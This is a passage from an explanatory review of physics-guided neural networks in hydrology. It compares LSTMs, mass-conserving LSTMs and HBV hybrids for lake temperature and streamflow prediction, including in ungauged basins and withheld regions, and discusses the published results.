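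In the 2018 paper, the network with only a penalty, trained on 2% of the measurements, beat a GLM calibrated on all of them, which had an error of 2.25 °C. In the 2020 paper, Jia and colleagues reported a lower error of 1.84 °C for the fully calibrated GLM. With 2% of the measurements, the pretrained network did better than that, but the network with only a penalty did not.

A pretrained network can be more accurate than the simulation it was trained on. Before any training on real measurements, the network's error was 2.46 °C, compared with 2.95 °C for GLM. GLM divides the lake into layers that split and merge, which creates artificial temperature swings in deep water. The network only partly reproduced these swings, and its smoother predictions were closer to the lake's real temperatures.

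These tests show that simulated data can replace missing measurements, but they involve little extrapolation. The training years come before and after the test years, and the GLM simulations covered the test years' weather. The network also trained on only one lake. Kratzert and colleagues' objection to single-basin river models may therefore apply here too, since measurements from many other lakes might have provided the same benefit.

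### Simulations of the wrong lake or climate

Jia and colleagues also pretrained networks on simulated lakes unlike Mendota. With a barrel-shaped lake, the error after training on 2% of the measurements was 1.62 °C, almost as low as with the ordinary simulation. With a lake shaped like a martini glass, it was 2.22 °C, slightly worse than the 2.15 °C of a penalized network without any pretraining. The martini-glass simulation still helped when only 16 measurements were available, lowering the error from 4.11 to 3.03 °C. Pretraining can therefore work despite moderate mistakes in the simulator, but a badly wrong simulator stops helping once there are enough real data to learn from.

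Another of their experiments comes close to testing a penalty under a change of climate. They pretrained networks on a lake simulated with Florida weather, then applied them to Mendota without further training. Conservation of energy holds in both places, but the penalty did almost nothing to prevent large errors. The 2018 paper reports an error of 9.01 °C without the penalty and 8.66 °C with it, and the 2020 paper reports 9.11 °C with it. GLM's own inaccuracy accounts for some of the error. Training on 2% of Mendota's measurements then reduced the errors to 1.93 °C without the penalty and 1.76 °C with it.

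Read, Jia and colleagues (2019) tested the method under harder conditions in *Process-guided deep learning predictions of lake water temperature*. They compared a plain LSTM, a process-based model and a "process-guided" LSTM, training them on sparse data and also withholding seasons and warm years so that the models had to predict outside their training range. The guided network was pretrained on output from an uncalibrated process-based model and also had an energy penalty, according to the study's US Geological Survey data release, *Process-guided deep learning water temperature predictions*.

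On two closely studied lakes, the guided network was the most accurate, but only when the simulated data varied more than the real training data. This suggests that the simulations helped by widening the range of conditions in training. The guided network always included the penalty, so the penalty evidently wasn't enough by itself to make it the most accurate. Across 68 lakes, the median error was 1.65 °C for the guided network, 1.78 °C for the plain LSTM and 2.03 °C for the process-based model. The guided network's advantage was modest, and these figures don't show how much of it came from the penalty and how much from the pretraining.

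The lake results support parts of both hypotheses about generalization. Physical knowledge improved the networks, as supporters of built-in structure would expect. But most of the measurable gain came from the extra training examples generated from physics, which fits the view that models generalize well when their training data cover more of the world.

### A process-based model's output as an input

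For rivers, *Deep Learning for Operational Streamflow Forecasts* (Frame, 2022) tested whether an LSTM could benefit from the US National Water Model, a large process-based model that the National Weather Service uses for forecasting. The study compared three LSTMs, all of which received fixed properties of the basins. The first also received the weather, the second received the National Water Model's output, including its simulated flow, soil moisture and snow, and the third received both.

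In the 531 basins they had been trained on, the three LSTMs performed almost equally well in years outside the training period. Their median NSE was 0.74 with only weather inputs, 0.73 with only the National Water Model's output and 0.75 with both. The National Water Model itself had a median NSE of 0.62.

Frame then trained new LSTMs on only the 480 basins where the government's modelers had calibrated the National Water Model. The remaining 51 basins served as ungauged basins. The table compares the scores in those 51 basins with the scores of LSTMs that had trained on them:

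| LSTM inputs | Median NSE, basins in training | Median NSE, basins left out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather only | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| National Water Model output only | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.15 |

Frame concludes that the combined models lose accuracy in ungauged basins and that pure networks do not. The scores support a weaker claim, because the weather-only LSTM also lost accuracy, about half as much as the combined models did. All three LSTMs still outscored the National Water Model, whose median score in these basins was 0.48.

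The mean scores make the difference look much larger than it was. The mean NSE was 0.51 with weather inputs alone and 0.13 with both sets of inputs, but two basins smaller than 8 square kilometers caused most of that gap. Without them, both means were 0.56. The medians are more informative, although 51 basins is a small sample.

### How a flawed input misleads a network

A network that takes a process-based model's output as an input learns to correct that model's errors, which may differ in other basins. Suppose the process-based model simulates 8 mm whenever the river carries 10 mm in the training basins. The network learns to multiply the simulated flow by 1.25. In a new basin, the same model simulates 13 mm when the river carries 10 mm. The learned correction raises this to about 16 mm, which roughly doubles the error. A network that uses only weather data doesn't learn this correction.

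Frame's experiment probably created a shift of this kind. The National Water Model had a median NSE of 0.64 in the basins where modelers had calibrated it and 0.48 in the others, so the relationship between its output and the real flow must have differed somewhat across the two groups.

A network that also receives the weather may still rely on a misleading input, because training rewards the use of any input that helps in the training basins. When Frame estimated how much each input contributed to the predictions, precipitation ranked first and the National Water Model's simulated flow second. Even in basins the LSTM had trained on, adding the National Water Model's output could make it less accurate, as happened in parts of the northern plains where the National Water Model was especially poor. The extra input tended to help more in basins with deeper snow, which the National Water Model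 seems to simulate well.

Such an input can add only a limited amount, because the National Water Model calculates its output from weather data and has no separate source of information about the day's flow. It uses hourly weather on a fine grid, while the LSTM received daily averages over the basin, and its equations may put the information in a more useful form. But errors in those equations can also destroy information. An LSTM that received only the National Water Model's land-surface variables, such as soil moisture and snow, predicted flow better than the complete National Water Model did.

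The network also does not necessarily acquire the physical behavior of the model that supplies its inputs. In 101 of the basins, the river sometimes ran dry. The National Water Model simulated dry periods in 56 of these basins, and the weather-only LSTM did in 35. The LSTM with both sets of inputs simulated them in 29, and the LSTM with only the National Water Model's output did in 25.

### Tests from 2026

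Newer studies still add penalties to networks, but there is little direct evidence that penalties help under a real shift. In *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Short-Term Flood Prediction*, Gebre, Talreja and Hashemi-Beni (2026) trained the same LSTM on one CAMELS basin with and without a penalty. The penalty applies when it rains and the predicted flow is lower three days later. With the penalty, NSE rose from 0.24 to 0.26 using all the training data, and from 0.20 to 0.23 using 5% of it.

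These gains are small, and both networks performed poorly compared with LSTMs trained on many basins, which often score above 0.7. The penalty also enforces a rule that does not always hold, since a river may keep falling for days after a large storm despite a light shower. To imitate an extreme climate, Gebre and colleagues doubled the rain in the input. They report that the penalized network's predicted flow rose consistently, while the plain network's leveled off and fluctuated. The penalized network's response is more plausible, but no measured flow exists for this invented weather, so the test cannot show that its predictions were more accurate.

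Lehembre, Audigane and colleagues (2026), in *Physical knowledge on historical data matters more than enforcing physical constraints*, predicted groundwater levels in twelve French wells. They compared networks that apply groundwater equations to past data, to the forecast or to both, and concluded that the equations matter more when applied to past data. Their full model was the most accurate on five of the twelve. However, the part of the network that processes past data also passes estimated physical quantities to the forecast as inputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a penalty in the training loss.

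*Physics-Informed CNN-LSTM for Street-Scale Urban Flood Prediction* (2026) isolates the effect of its penalties by adding and removing them while keeping the network and dataset fixed. This is a sound way to measure their effect on familiar data, but it doesn't test them in a different city or climate. *Reconstructing GRACE Terrestrial Water Storage with Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a water-balance penalty and calls it promising for arid regions and extreme events, where purely data-driven training has done poorly. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Jia and colleagues' Florida experiment gives some reason to doubt it.

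Some modelers use stricter methods than penalties alone. In *Reconstruction of Global Groundwater Storage Anomaly from GRACE Satellite Gravimetry*, Sarkar, Sarkar and Haydar (2026) built a limit into the model that keeps the groundwater trend at each location within the net moisture that the atmosphere can supply.

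## Forcing a network to conserve water

Unlike a penalty, a rule built into a network's calculations applies to every input. *MC-LSTM* (Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues, 2021) builds conservation of mass into an LSTM this way. Conservation is the only physical law in the resulting mass-conserving LSTM, or MC-LSTM, which has no melt rule, soil curve or other equation from hydrology. Comparing it with an ordinary LSTM therefore comes close to measuring how much one exactly true law helps, without the doubtful assumptions that accompany that law in a model like HBV.

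### How the MC-LSTM moves water

The MC-LSTM's memory cells store water, measured in millimeters. Rain adds to this water, while the other inputs, such as temperature and soil properties, only influence where it goes.

Each day, the network first divides the rain P among the cells. It calculates a score s for each cell from the day's inputs and the current distribution of water, then converts the scores into shares:

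$$i_k = \frac{\sigma(s_k)}{\sum_j \sigma(s_j)}$$

The shares are positive and sum to 1. The network then moves water that was already in the cells. The fraction of cell j's water that goes to cell k comes from a second set of scores:

$$R_{kj} = \frac{\max(S_{kj}, 0)}{\sum_l \max(S_{lj}, 0)}$$

Each column of the matrix R sums to 1, so all the water in a cell either stays there or moves to another cell. A fraction in R can also be exactly 0. Hoedt and colleagues suspect this is why the formula worked better than the alternatives they tried, since groundwater, for example, never turns directly into snow.

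After these two steps the cells hold

$$m_t = R_t \, c_{t-1} + i_t P_t$$

The output gate o then releases a fraction of each cell's water and keeps the rest:

$$h_t = o_t \odot m_t, \qquad c_t = (1 - o_t) \odot m_t$$

The predicted river flow is the sum of h over all cells except one, a sink that Hoedt and colleagues call a trash cell. The water this cell releases leaves the basin without passing the gauge, mainly by evaporation.

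Using invented numbers, suppose that on the earlier spring day with 20 mm of rain, a small network has three cells. The snow cell holds 60 mm, the ground cell holds 100 mm and the sink is empty. The network puts 19 mm of the rain in the ground and 1 mm in the sink. It also moves 20% of the snow into the ground and 1% of the ground's original 100 mm into the sink. The snow cell now holds 48 mm, the ground 19 + 12 + 99 = 130 mm and the sink 2 mm, which add up to the original 160 mm plus the 20 mm of rain. If the output gate then releases 5% of the ground's water and everything in the sink, the river receives 6.5 mm, 2 mm evaporates and 171.5 mm remains.

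The proof that the network never creates or destroys water takes two lines. Adding up the water in all the cells before any is released gives

$$\sum_k m_{k,t} = \sum_j c_{j,t-1} \sum_k R_{kj} + P_t \sum_k i_k = \sum_j c_{j,t-1} + P_t$$

because the columns of R and the shares i each sum to 1. The output gate only splits m into h and c, so

$$\sum_k c_{k,t} = \sum_k c_{k,t-1} + P_t - \sum_k h_{k,t}$$

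In the MC-LSTM, today's storage equals yesterday's storage plus rain minus released water. This holds for any weights, even before training. The model also has no fixed upper limit on its predictions, because a cell can release as much water as it holds.

### Data that obey the law

Hoedt and colleagues first tried the network on problems where the data conserve a quantity exactly. In one, the network reads a list of 100 numbers between 0 and 0.5, two of them marked, and has to output the sum of the marked pair. They trained both networks on this task and then changed the lists. The table gives the mean squared errors:

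| Test lists | MC-LSTM | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 numbers instead of 100 | 0.009 | 0.727 |
| Numbers up to 5 instead of 0.5 | 0.8 | 21.4 |
| 20 marked numbers instead of 2 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| 500 numbers up to 2.5, with 10 marked | 4.0 | 54.6 |

Both networks did well on lists like those they were trained on. On other lists, the LSTM's error was at least 13 times as large as the MC-LSTM's. Supporters of built-in structure predict this pattern. It arises because many functions add small numbers correctly, and the conservation rule excludes most of those that fail on large ones. But the task suits the rule unusually well, because a network that stores the marked numbers without losing anything has almost solved it.

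On rivers, however, the LSTM did better overall. Hoedt and colleagues trained both networks on 447 CAMELS basins and tested them on other years in the same basins. An average of ten MC-LSTMs had a median NSE of 0.744, compared with 0.763 for ten LSTMs. The best process-based model, an average of 100 calibrated versions of HBV, reached 0.676. The MC-LSTM did slightly better on the highest 2% of flows, underestimating them by 14.7%, compared with 15.7% for the LSTM.

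They also disabled conservation in one part of the MC-LSTM at a time, using five random basins. The average NSE fell from 0.64 for the intact network to 0.60 when the shares of rain no longer had to sum to 1, and to 0.55 when released water also stayed in the cells. It fell to −4.2 when the matrix R could create or destroy water, probably more because of numerical instability than hydrology. A matrix that enlarges the stores by 1% a day multiplies them by 38 in a year, and in one basin all nine training runs failed. These tests show that the MC-LSTM's design depends on conservation, but an ordinary LSTM works without that constraint and was more accurate on rivers.

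### A true law and false measurements

The water in a real basin balances, but the measurements that a model receives may not.

Suppose that in one year the gauges record 100 mm of rain and 130 mm of runoff, and that the basin stores as much water at the end as at the beginning. The water balance then gives

$$E = P - Q - \Delta S = 100 - 130 - 0 = -30 \text{ mm}$$

Suppose a basin's records show 100 mm of rain and 130 mm of runoff in a year, and its storage doesn't change. Balancing these figures would require negative evaporation, which is impossible over a year, so at least one measurement must be wrong or water must have entered the basin from elsewhere. A model that conserves water and ends the year with unchanged storage can release at most 100 mm, so it underestimates the recorded runoff by at least 30 mm. If it evaporates 50 mm, it underestimates runoff by 80 mm. It could draw on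 its stores for a while, but a store of 200 mm that loses 30 mm a year is empty within seven years. An ordinary LSTM doesn't have to conserve water, so it can learn to output 1.3 times the recorded rain.

The opposite error, recording too much rain, does much less harm to the MC-LSTM because the network can send the surplus to its sink. The sink has no physical limit, although a later variant ties it to PET. The main effect of the conservation rule is therefore that, over time, the modeled river cannot carry more water than the recorded rain and the initial storage supplied. This limit matters most where gauges miss rain or snow, or where groundwater flows in from a neighboring basin.

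The rain data are known to contain errors. Hoedt and colleagues tried to allow for them by adding a small network that could rescale each day's rain, with a penalty that kept the scaling factor close to 1. This model was less accurate than the one without rescaling, so letting a model correct the rain doesn't guarantee better predictions.

### Two floods in Oregon

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues examined four of the largest floods in their data and found a possible example of missing rain. In two Oregon basins, more water flowed past the gauge during the flood than was recorded as rain on the same days. HBV and the hybrid both conserve water, and the floods they simulated were too small.

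One explanation is that the recorded rainfall is too low. Rain gauges can malfunction, and if a basin has only a few, they may miss the heaviest part of a storm, so estimates of its average rainfall tend to be more biased in extreme events. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suggest giving the hybrid a daily parameter that rescales the rainfall. A similar change did not help the MC-LSTM, though it might work better in a different model.

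Their other explanation is melting snow or ice. Water that fell as snow weeks earlier would add to the flood but not to the rainfall of those days, and the dates of both floods make this possible. The measurements may then balance over the whole season, and the error would come from HBV's snow equations, which did not produce the melt, rather than from conserving water. Rain and flow measurements during the flood cannot show which explanation is right, but measurements of the snowpack before and after it might.

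In the other two basins, the recorded rain was about equal to the flow or larger. The model therefore had enough water but released it too slowly, and the simulated floods were much too small. Conservation explains at most half of the failures, even in this small group of extreme cases.

### How much accuracy the law costs

The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that LSTMs might outperform process-based models because they can learn to correct measurement errors. If so, forcing an LSTM to conserve water should remove most of its advantage. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues tested this prediction in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (2023), using the MC-LSTM, a version of the LSTM that must conserve mass.

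Frame and colleagues compared three models on 531 CAMELS basins. They calibrated SAC-SMA, a process-based model that the US National Weather Service has long used, separately for each basin. The other two models, an LSTM and an MC-LSTM, were each trained on all the basins together. All three were calibrated or trained on data from October 1999 to September 2008 and tested on the preceding ten years. To vary the errors in the rain data, the researchers ran the experiment with two weather datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, which differ in long-term rainfall, especially in the eastern United States.

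The published study reports NSE, KGE and mutual information, which measures how much the simulated flow reveals about the observed flow. An earlier version in Frame's dissertation also examines single storms. For each storm, it compares the simulated and observed runoff ratios, meaning the flow divided by the rain, and reports how closely they agree as a coefficient of determination, r². The last column below is the share of the LSTM's lead over SAC-SMA that disappears when the network has to conserve water:

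| Score | Weather data | LSTM | MC-LSTM | SAC-SMA | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median NSE | Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 8% |
| Median NSE | NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0% |
| Median KGE | Daymet | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0% |
| Median KGE | NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0% |
| Mutual information, all basins | Daymet | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 43% |
| Mutual information, all basins | NLDAS | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 40% |
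| r² of storm runoff ratios | Daymet | 0.897 | 0.866 | 0.752 | 21% |
| r² of storm runoff ratios | NLDAS | 0.903 | 0.849 | 0.831 | 75% |

Frame and colleagues conclude that conservation makes models somewhat less accurate but explains only a small fraction of the gap. The standard scores support this conclusion. The differences in NSE between the two networks are within the margin of error, and a second test period, from 1996 to 2014, gave similar results. The LSTM had a higher KGE than the MC-LSTM in 323 of 531 basins with Daymet, but in only 249 with NLDAS. Hoedt and colleagues' earlier scores suggest a somewhat larger loss of accuracy, with conservation accounting for about 12% of the LSTM's lead over SAC-SMA and 22% of its lead over the best version of HBV.

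Given the other measures, "a small fraction" seems too strong as a general statement. Conservation removed about 40% of the lead in mutual information and, with one dataset, most of the lead in storm runoff ratios. These shares are imprecise because the leads are small. But a larger effect on single storms is plausible, because rainfall errors partly cancel over a year and can't do so within one storm.

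The networks may also differ for reasons other than the conservation law, such as how the MC-LSTM handles its sink. Frame and colleagues therefore treat the difference between the networks as an upper limit on the harm from conservation.

SAC-SMA simulated far too much flow in the eastern United States when run with Daymet, so Frame and colleagues concluded that Daymet probably overestimates rainfall there. SAC-SMA was less accurate with Daymet than with NLDAS, but both networks were more accurate with Daymet. The MC-LSTM conserves water as strictly as SAC-SMA does, so conservation alone cannot explain SAC-SMA's lower accuracy with Daymet.

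However, the MC-LSTM's sink can absorb surplus rain. The experiment provides less evidence about places where the record contains too little rain, and a median over 530 basins could hide a substantial loss of accuracy in a few of them. Although enforcing conservation reduced accuracy only slightly on average, it could still reduce it a lot in basins like the two in Oregon, if missing rain caused the problem there.

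Frame and colleagues also argue that, in general, a constraint only reduces the set of functions a network can learn, so it should lower accuracy unless it supplies useful information that the data lack. They acknowledge that it might still help when training data are limited. For rivers, the data seem to have supplied most of what the law could add, since the unconstrained LSTM reproduced total flow over the ten test years about as well as the MC-LSTM did. In the addition task, by contrast, the training lists contained no large numbers, and the law supplied the missing information. The argument is convincing for other years in well-measured basins, but it doesn't show what happens under a larger shift.

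### Relaxing the law

Yuan-Heng Wang and Hoshin Gupta took an intermediate approach in *A mass-conserving-perceptron for machine-learning-based modeling of geoscientific systems* (2024), introducing a network unit that contains a single store of water. Each day, a learned fraction of the store goes to the river, another evaporates, and the rest remains. Modelers can join several units into a larger network.

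The strict version accepts all the recorded rain and lets water leave only through the river or by evaporation. *Towards Interpretable Physical-Conceptual Catchment-Scale Hydrological Modeling using the Mass-Conserving-Perceptron* (Wang and Gupta, 2024) describes two ways to loosen these constraints. An input gate can correct a systematic bias in the rain measurements. A "mass relaxation gate", with a value between −1 and 1, lets water cross the basin's boundary underground. The gate is positive when the store is very wet, so that water leaves, and negative when the store is very dry, so that water enters. With a gate value of −0.02, a store of 100 mm would gain 2 mm that day. In the example with 100 mm of rain and 130 mm of runoff, such a gate could supply the missing 30 mm.

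Wang and Gupta tested the relaxation gate on the Leaf River in Mississippi. It significantly improved the simulation of baseflow, the slow flow that groundwater provides between storms. Another change, a path that lets some rain bypass the soil store, improved the timing and shape of floods without relaxing conservation. Improving how the model routes water can therefore matter as much as relaxing conservation. Because the test covered only one river, it is hard to say how often relaxation would help elsewhere.

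A larger study suggests that strict conservation need not make a small model less accurate. In *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent*, Wang and Gupta (2026) fitted networks of these mass-conserving units and small LSTMs separately to each of 513 American basins. The best networks of each kind had the same median score, 0.90 on a rescaled version of KGE, but the mass-conserving networks needed an average of 69 parameters, compared with 116 for the LSTMs. However, LSTMs trained on single basins are a weak standard of comparison, as Kratzert and colleagues have argued. The study also included networks with relaxed conservation, but its comparison of the best networks does not isolate the effect of relaxing it.

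### What a closed water budget is good for

Frame and colleagues criticize the use of a water-conservation constraint to predict flow at a gauge, but they consider it essential in models of the whole Earth system. In those models, water that leaves the land has to reappear in the ocean or the air, and small losses accumulate. A simulation that lost 1% of its water each year would have only 37% left after a century.

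Conserving water also makes a network's cells easier to interpret. The MC-LSTM's cells hold millimeters of water, so a modeler can trace a storm's water through them. In one basin, Hoedt and colleagues found that the combined content of a few cells had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the snowpack simulated by an established snow model, although they had given the network no snow data. They suggest that modelers could train particular cells on measurements of soil moisture or groundwater.

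A model can balance its water budget and still assign water to the wrong places. If the rain gauges read 20% too high, the MC-LSTM can send the surplus to its sink, where a modeler might mistake it for evaporation. A relaxation gate may represent real groundwater or only make up for missing rain. Wang and Gupta (2026) warn that accurate predictions do not show that a model has identified a basin's real stores, and that several model structures can predict flow equally well.

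A strict water budget can still help expose bad data. An LSTM that has learned to multiply the rain by 1.3 gives no sign that the gauges are wrong, and its correction may fail in a region with better gauges. A model that conserves water falls 30 mm short, which gives hydrologists a reason to check the record.

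## Transfer to rivers without gauges

Only a few percent of the world's river basins have a gauge, and public flow records tend to be shortest in poorer countries, which are often the most vulnerable to floods. The International Association of Hydrological Sciences devoted the decade from 2003 to 2012 to this problem and concluded at the end that much of the success had come in basins with gauges (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2023, *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts*). An ungauged basin has weather data and maps of its soils and slopes but no measured flow for calibration, so any model used there relies on what the basin has in common with others.

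### Borrowing from gauged basins

With a bucket model, modelers borrow parameters. The simplest method copies them from the nearest or most similar basin with a gauge. A more systematic one uses a transfer function, a formula that turns mapped properties into parameters, such as

$$FC = a + b \times \text{clay}$$

Here FC is the soil's water capacity in HBV and clay is the percentage of clay in the soil. Modelers fit a and b once, to the flow of all the gauged basins together. With invented values of 100 mm for a and 3 mm for b, a soil with 20% clay has a capacity of 160 mm. The method's weakness is that the equation may have the wrong form. If the capacity also depends on root depth, for example, no values of a and b will be right everywhere.

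A regional LSTM uses the same weights everywhere, so for an ungauged basin the modeler only has to supply that basin's attributes and weather.

In the hybrid, a neural network replaces the transfer function, so nobody has to guess the formula. The network can still choose the wrong parameters for a new basin, but HBV's equations limit the effect. Suppose it gives the soil a capacity of 160 mm when 250 mm would be right. With 100 mm in the soil and β at 2, the model passes 39% of a storm's water to the groundwater instead of 16%. Its simulated floods will probably be too large, but it still conserves water and responds more strongly when the soil is wetter.

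### The LSTM that beat calibrated models

Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) made LSTMs the standard for ungauged basins with *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*. They divided 531 CAMELS basins into groups and predicted the flow in each group with LSTMs trained only on the other groups. They compared these predictions with those of the US National Water Model and of SAC-SMA, which was calibrated separately for each basin on 15 years of its own flow. Over 15 other years, the median NSE was 0.69 for the LSTM, 0.64 for SAC-SMA and 0.58 for the National Water Model.

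Kratzert and colleagues concluded that maps of soil, climate and terrain usually contain enough information about how basins differ to predict flow in ungauged ones. The LSTM's lead over SAC-SMA has also been used to argue that hydrological structure makes predictions worse, but it is not enough evidence on its own, because the models also differed in their training data. The LSTM, which has no hydrological equations, was trained on hundreds of basins, while SAC-SMA, which has them, was calibrated to one. Isolating the effect of the equations required training a process-based model on hundreds of basins too, which the hybrid later made possible.

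### From one country to the world

Nearing and colleagues extended the LSTM to 5,680 gauges worldwide. One LSTM processes the past 365 days of weather, and a second continues from there with seven days of weather forecasts. The researchers withheld a random tenth of the gauges at a time and also tested on years outside the training data. They compared the model with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a process-based system that European agencies run. Modelers had calibrated GloFAS at 1,144 of the gauges, in some cases on the same years used for testing, so the comparison favored GloFAS.

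The evaluation covered floods rather than daily flow. A prediction counted as correct if the simulated and observed flows crossed their respective thresholds for a given return period within two days of each other. The F1 score combines the share of predicted floods that occurred with the share of actual floods that the model predicted. For two-year floods, the LSTM had a higher F1 score than GloFAS at 70% of gauges. Its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the current day. However, each model's thresholds came from its own simulated record, so underestimating every flood by 30% would not lower a model's F1 score.

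Nearing and colleagues also withheld whole continents and climate zones from the LSTM's training data. With climate zones withheld, GloFAS did about as well as the LSTM on some standard scores, so the LSTM's lead depended partly on training on similar climates. The test favored GloFAS, though, because it still had calibration data from every climate zone, while the LSTM had none from the zone being tested.

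Google has since enlarged the training set to nearly 16,000 gauges, added weather forecasts from an AI model as an input, and revised the LSTM design, according to Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*. The new version now supplies Google's public flood forecasts. According to Google Research's *The next chapter in flood resilience*, it extends the range of reliable forecasts by six days in gauged basins and one day in ungauged basins.

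The gain in ungauged basins was small even though the number of gauges nearly tripled, but because three things changed at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed. A referee wrote in a comment published on the preprint platform EGUsphere (2026) that some test basins may have been ungauged for the old version and gauged for the new one. If so, part of the larger gain came from having local flow data.

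### Scattered basins and withheld regions

The best evidence on structure comes from Feng and colleagues, who ran both the LSTM and the HBV hybrid through the ungauged basin and ungauged region tests described earlier. They used two weather datasets, Maurer and Daymet. The table gives median scores over 531 basins for the hybrid whose parameters β and γ vary daily:

| Basins withheld | Weather data | LSTM, NSE | Hybrid, NSE | LSTM, KGE | Hybrid, KGE |
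|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | Maurer | 0.65 | 0.64 | about 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Random groups | Daymet | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Whole regions | Maurer | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Whole regions | Daymet | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

The two models were nearly equal on scattered basins, where the better one depended on the weather dataset. The hybrid did better on withheld regions with both datasets. From scattered basins to withheld regions, the LSTM's NSE fell by 0.10 or 0.11, depending on the dataset, and the hybrid's fell by 0.05 or 0.07. The drops can be compared directly here because both models underwent the same change in training and the same tests.

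Using Daymet instead of Maurer raised the hybrid's score more than the LSTM's. Feng and colleagues suspect that Maurer's rainfall is more biased, which would hurt the hybrid more.

The scores on random basins also help interpret the 2019 experiment. Feng and colleagues quote a median NSE of 0.53 for mHM, a process-based model with traditional transfer functions, even though its modelers had used every test basin in calibration. The hybrid reached 0.64 with the same weather data in basins it had not trained on. A model built on water-balance equations can therefore transfer well to scattered basins. Because mHM and the hybrid differ in both their equations and how they obtain parameters, the gap does not show how much a learned transfer function contributes by itself.

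The hybrid transferred slightly better when two of its parameters could change daily. That version scored 0.02 or 0.03 higher on withheld regions than the version with all parameters static, which scored 0.56 with Maurer and 0.60 with Daymet. Feng and colleagues had expected the more flexible version to overfit in some cases. They infer that overfitting depends on where a network can affect the calculation as well as on how many weights it has.

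To explain why the hybrid lost less accuracy, the researchers mapped the parameter β that the network estimated for each basin in a version with static parameters. The national pattern stayed much the same whether the basin was in training, withheld at random or withheld with its whole region, although the values differed in places such as the Dakotas and Florida. This fits their hypothesis that the hybrid learns a simple relationship between landscape and behavior that holds elsewhere. The evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true β of any basin, and a network could give the same wrong value every time.

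The exact size of the hybrid's lead may not be reliable. To save computing time, Feng and colleagues trained on ten years of data and did not average several runs of each model, although LSTM studies often do. Averaging might have raised the LSTM's score more than the hybrid's. The medians cover 531 basins, but there were only seven withheld regions. The hybrid led in nearly all regions outside the Great Plains. In the southern plains, which have flash floods and limestone that drains water underground, both models did equally badly.

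### Trends in high, mean and low flow

A model may predict daily flow well and still miss a gradual change, so Feng and colleagues tested whether the models reproduced ten-year trends. For each basin, they took one value per year, such as the mean flow, and calculated Sen's slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of years. If a river's mean flow in four years is 10, 12, 11 and 16 cubic meters per second, the six slopes are −1, 0.5, 2, 2, 2 and 5, and the trend is 2 per year. Using the median keeps one odd year from determining the result. They also calculated R², a measure of agreement that equals 1 when the simulated and observed trends match in every basin.

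When basins were withheld at random, both models reproduced the trends in mean flow (R² above 0.80) and high flow (R² above 0.70). When whole regions were withheld, the LSTM's R² fell from 0.87 to 0.64 for mean flow and from 0.76 to 0.27 for high flow, while the hybrid model's R² stayed at about 0.88 and 0.77, respectively. The LSTM underestimated the trend in basins that were becoming much wetter.

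These differences are far larger than the differences in NSE, and they matter more for planning for a changing climate. But they may depend on fewer basins, because Feng and colleagues measured the trends in cubic meters per second, so a few large rivers with strong trends can dominate R². The models were also trained and tested on the same years, so they had to predict trends in new places but not in a later climate.

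For low flow, neither model reached an R² of 0.40 on random basins, and the LSTM did better than the hybrid. When whole regions were withheld, the hybrid had an advantage in mean and high flow but not in low flow. Low flow is hard to predict because maps contain little information about what lies underground, dams alter the flow, and its trends are so small that a slight error has a large effect on R².

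The hybrid also trailed the LSTM on low-flow trends in basins that both models had trained on, so this weakness must come from something other than transfer. The most likely cause is HBV's simple groundwater stores. Conservation of water may add to the problem. Training gives the most weight to floods, and when the hybrid's parameters shift water toward floods, less remains for the dry season. An LSTM doesn't have to conserve water, so it can raise flood flows without lowering dry-season flows.

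### Withheld continents

In *Deep Dive into Hydrologic Simulations at Global Scale*, Feng, Beck and colleagues repeated the comparison with 3,753 basins around the world. They first withheld random tenths of the basins from training. The median KGE on the withheld basins was 0.67 for the LSTM, 0.64 for the hybrid and 0.46 for a traditional method with linear transfer functions. The hybrid's lead over the traditional method is evidence for learned transfer functions, but the withheld basins were scattered among the training basins, and the LSTM still did slightly better on them.

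The ranking changed again when whole continents were withheld from training. Trained without any European basins, the hybrid had a median KGE of 0.58 in Europe, compared with 0.52 for the LSTM. In South America, the hybrid with static parameters scored 0.31 and the LSTM 0.28. The hybrid with daily parameters did worse there than the static one, so the extra freedom that had helped in American regions hurt here. All the South American scores are low, and some of the gauge records there appear to contain errors.

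The global study also shows what HBV lacks. These are median KGE scores in two climates, for other years in basins that both models had trained on:

| Climate | LSTM | Hybrid, daily parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Polar (139 basins) | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Cold (1,593 basins) | 0.78 | 0.71 |

HBV does not represent glaciers or frozen soil. It also cannot represent wetlands on the northern plains of North America that hold snowmelt until they fill and spill into one another. Snow gauges also miss some of the snow, and the hybrid cannot add the missing water.

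Both models did worst in arid basins. HBV's lowest store releases a fixed fraction of its water each day, so the simulated river keeps flowing when a real one would dry up. Daily data also average out the short storms that cause flash floods. Many dry regions have dams and irrigation, which HBV leaves out. Feng and colleagues suggest that water use by people and farms explains the hybrid's poor results in part of Brazil.

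The hybrid would still have all these gaps in an ungauged region. A network that sets HBV's parameters can compensate for some of them, but no parameter value can make HBV simulate a glacier. HBV's structure helped the hybrid overall in Europe, but it might hurt in a withheld region full of glaciers, where HBV would be wrong in every basin.

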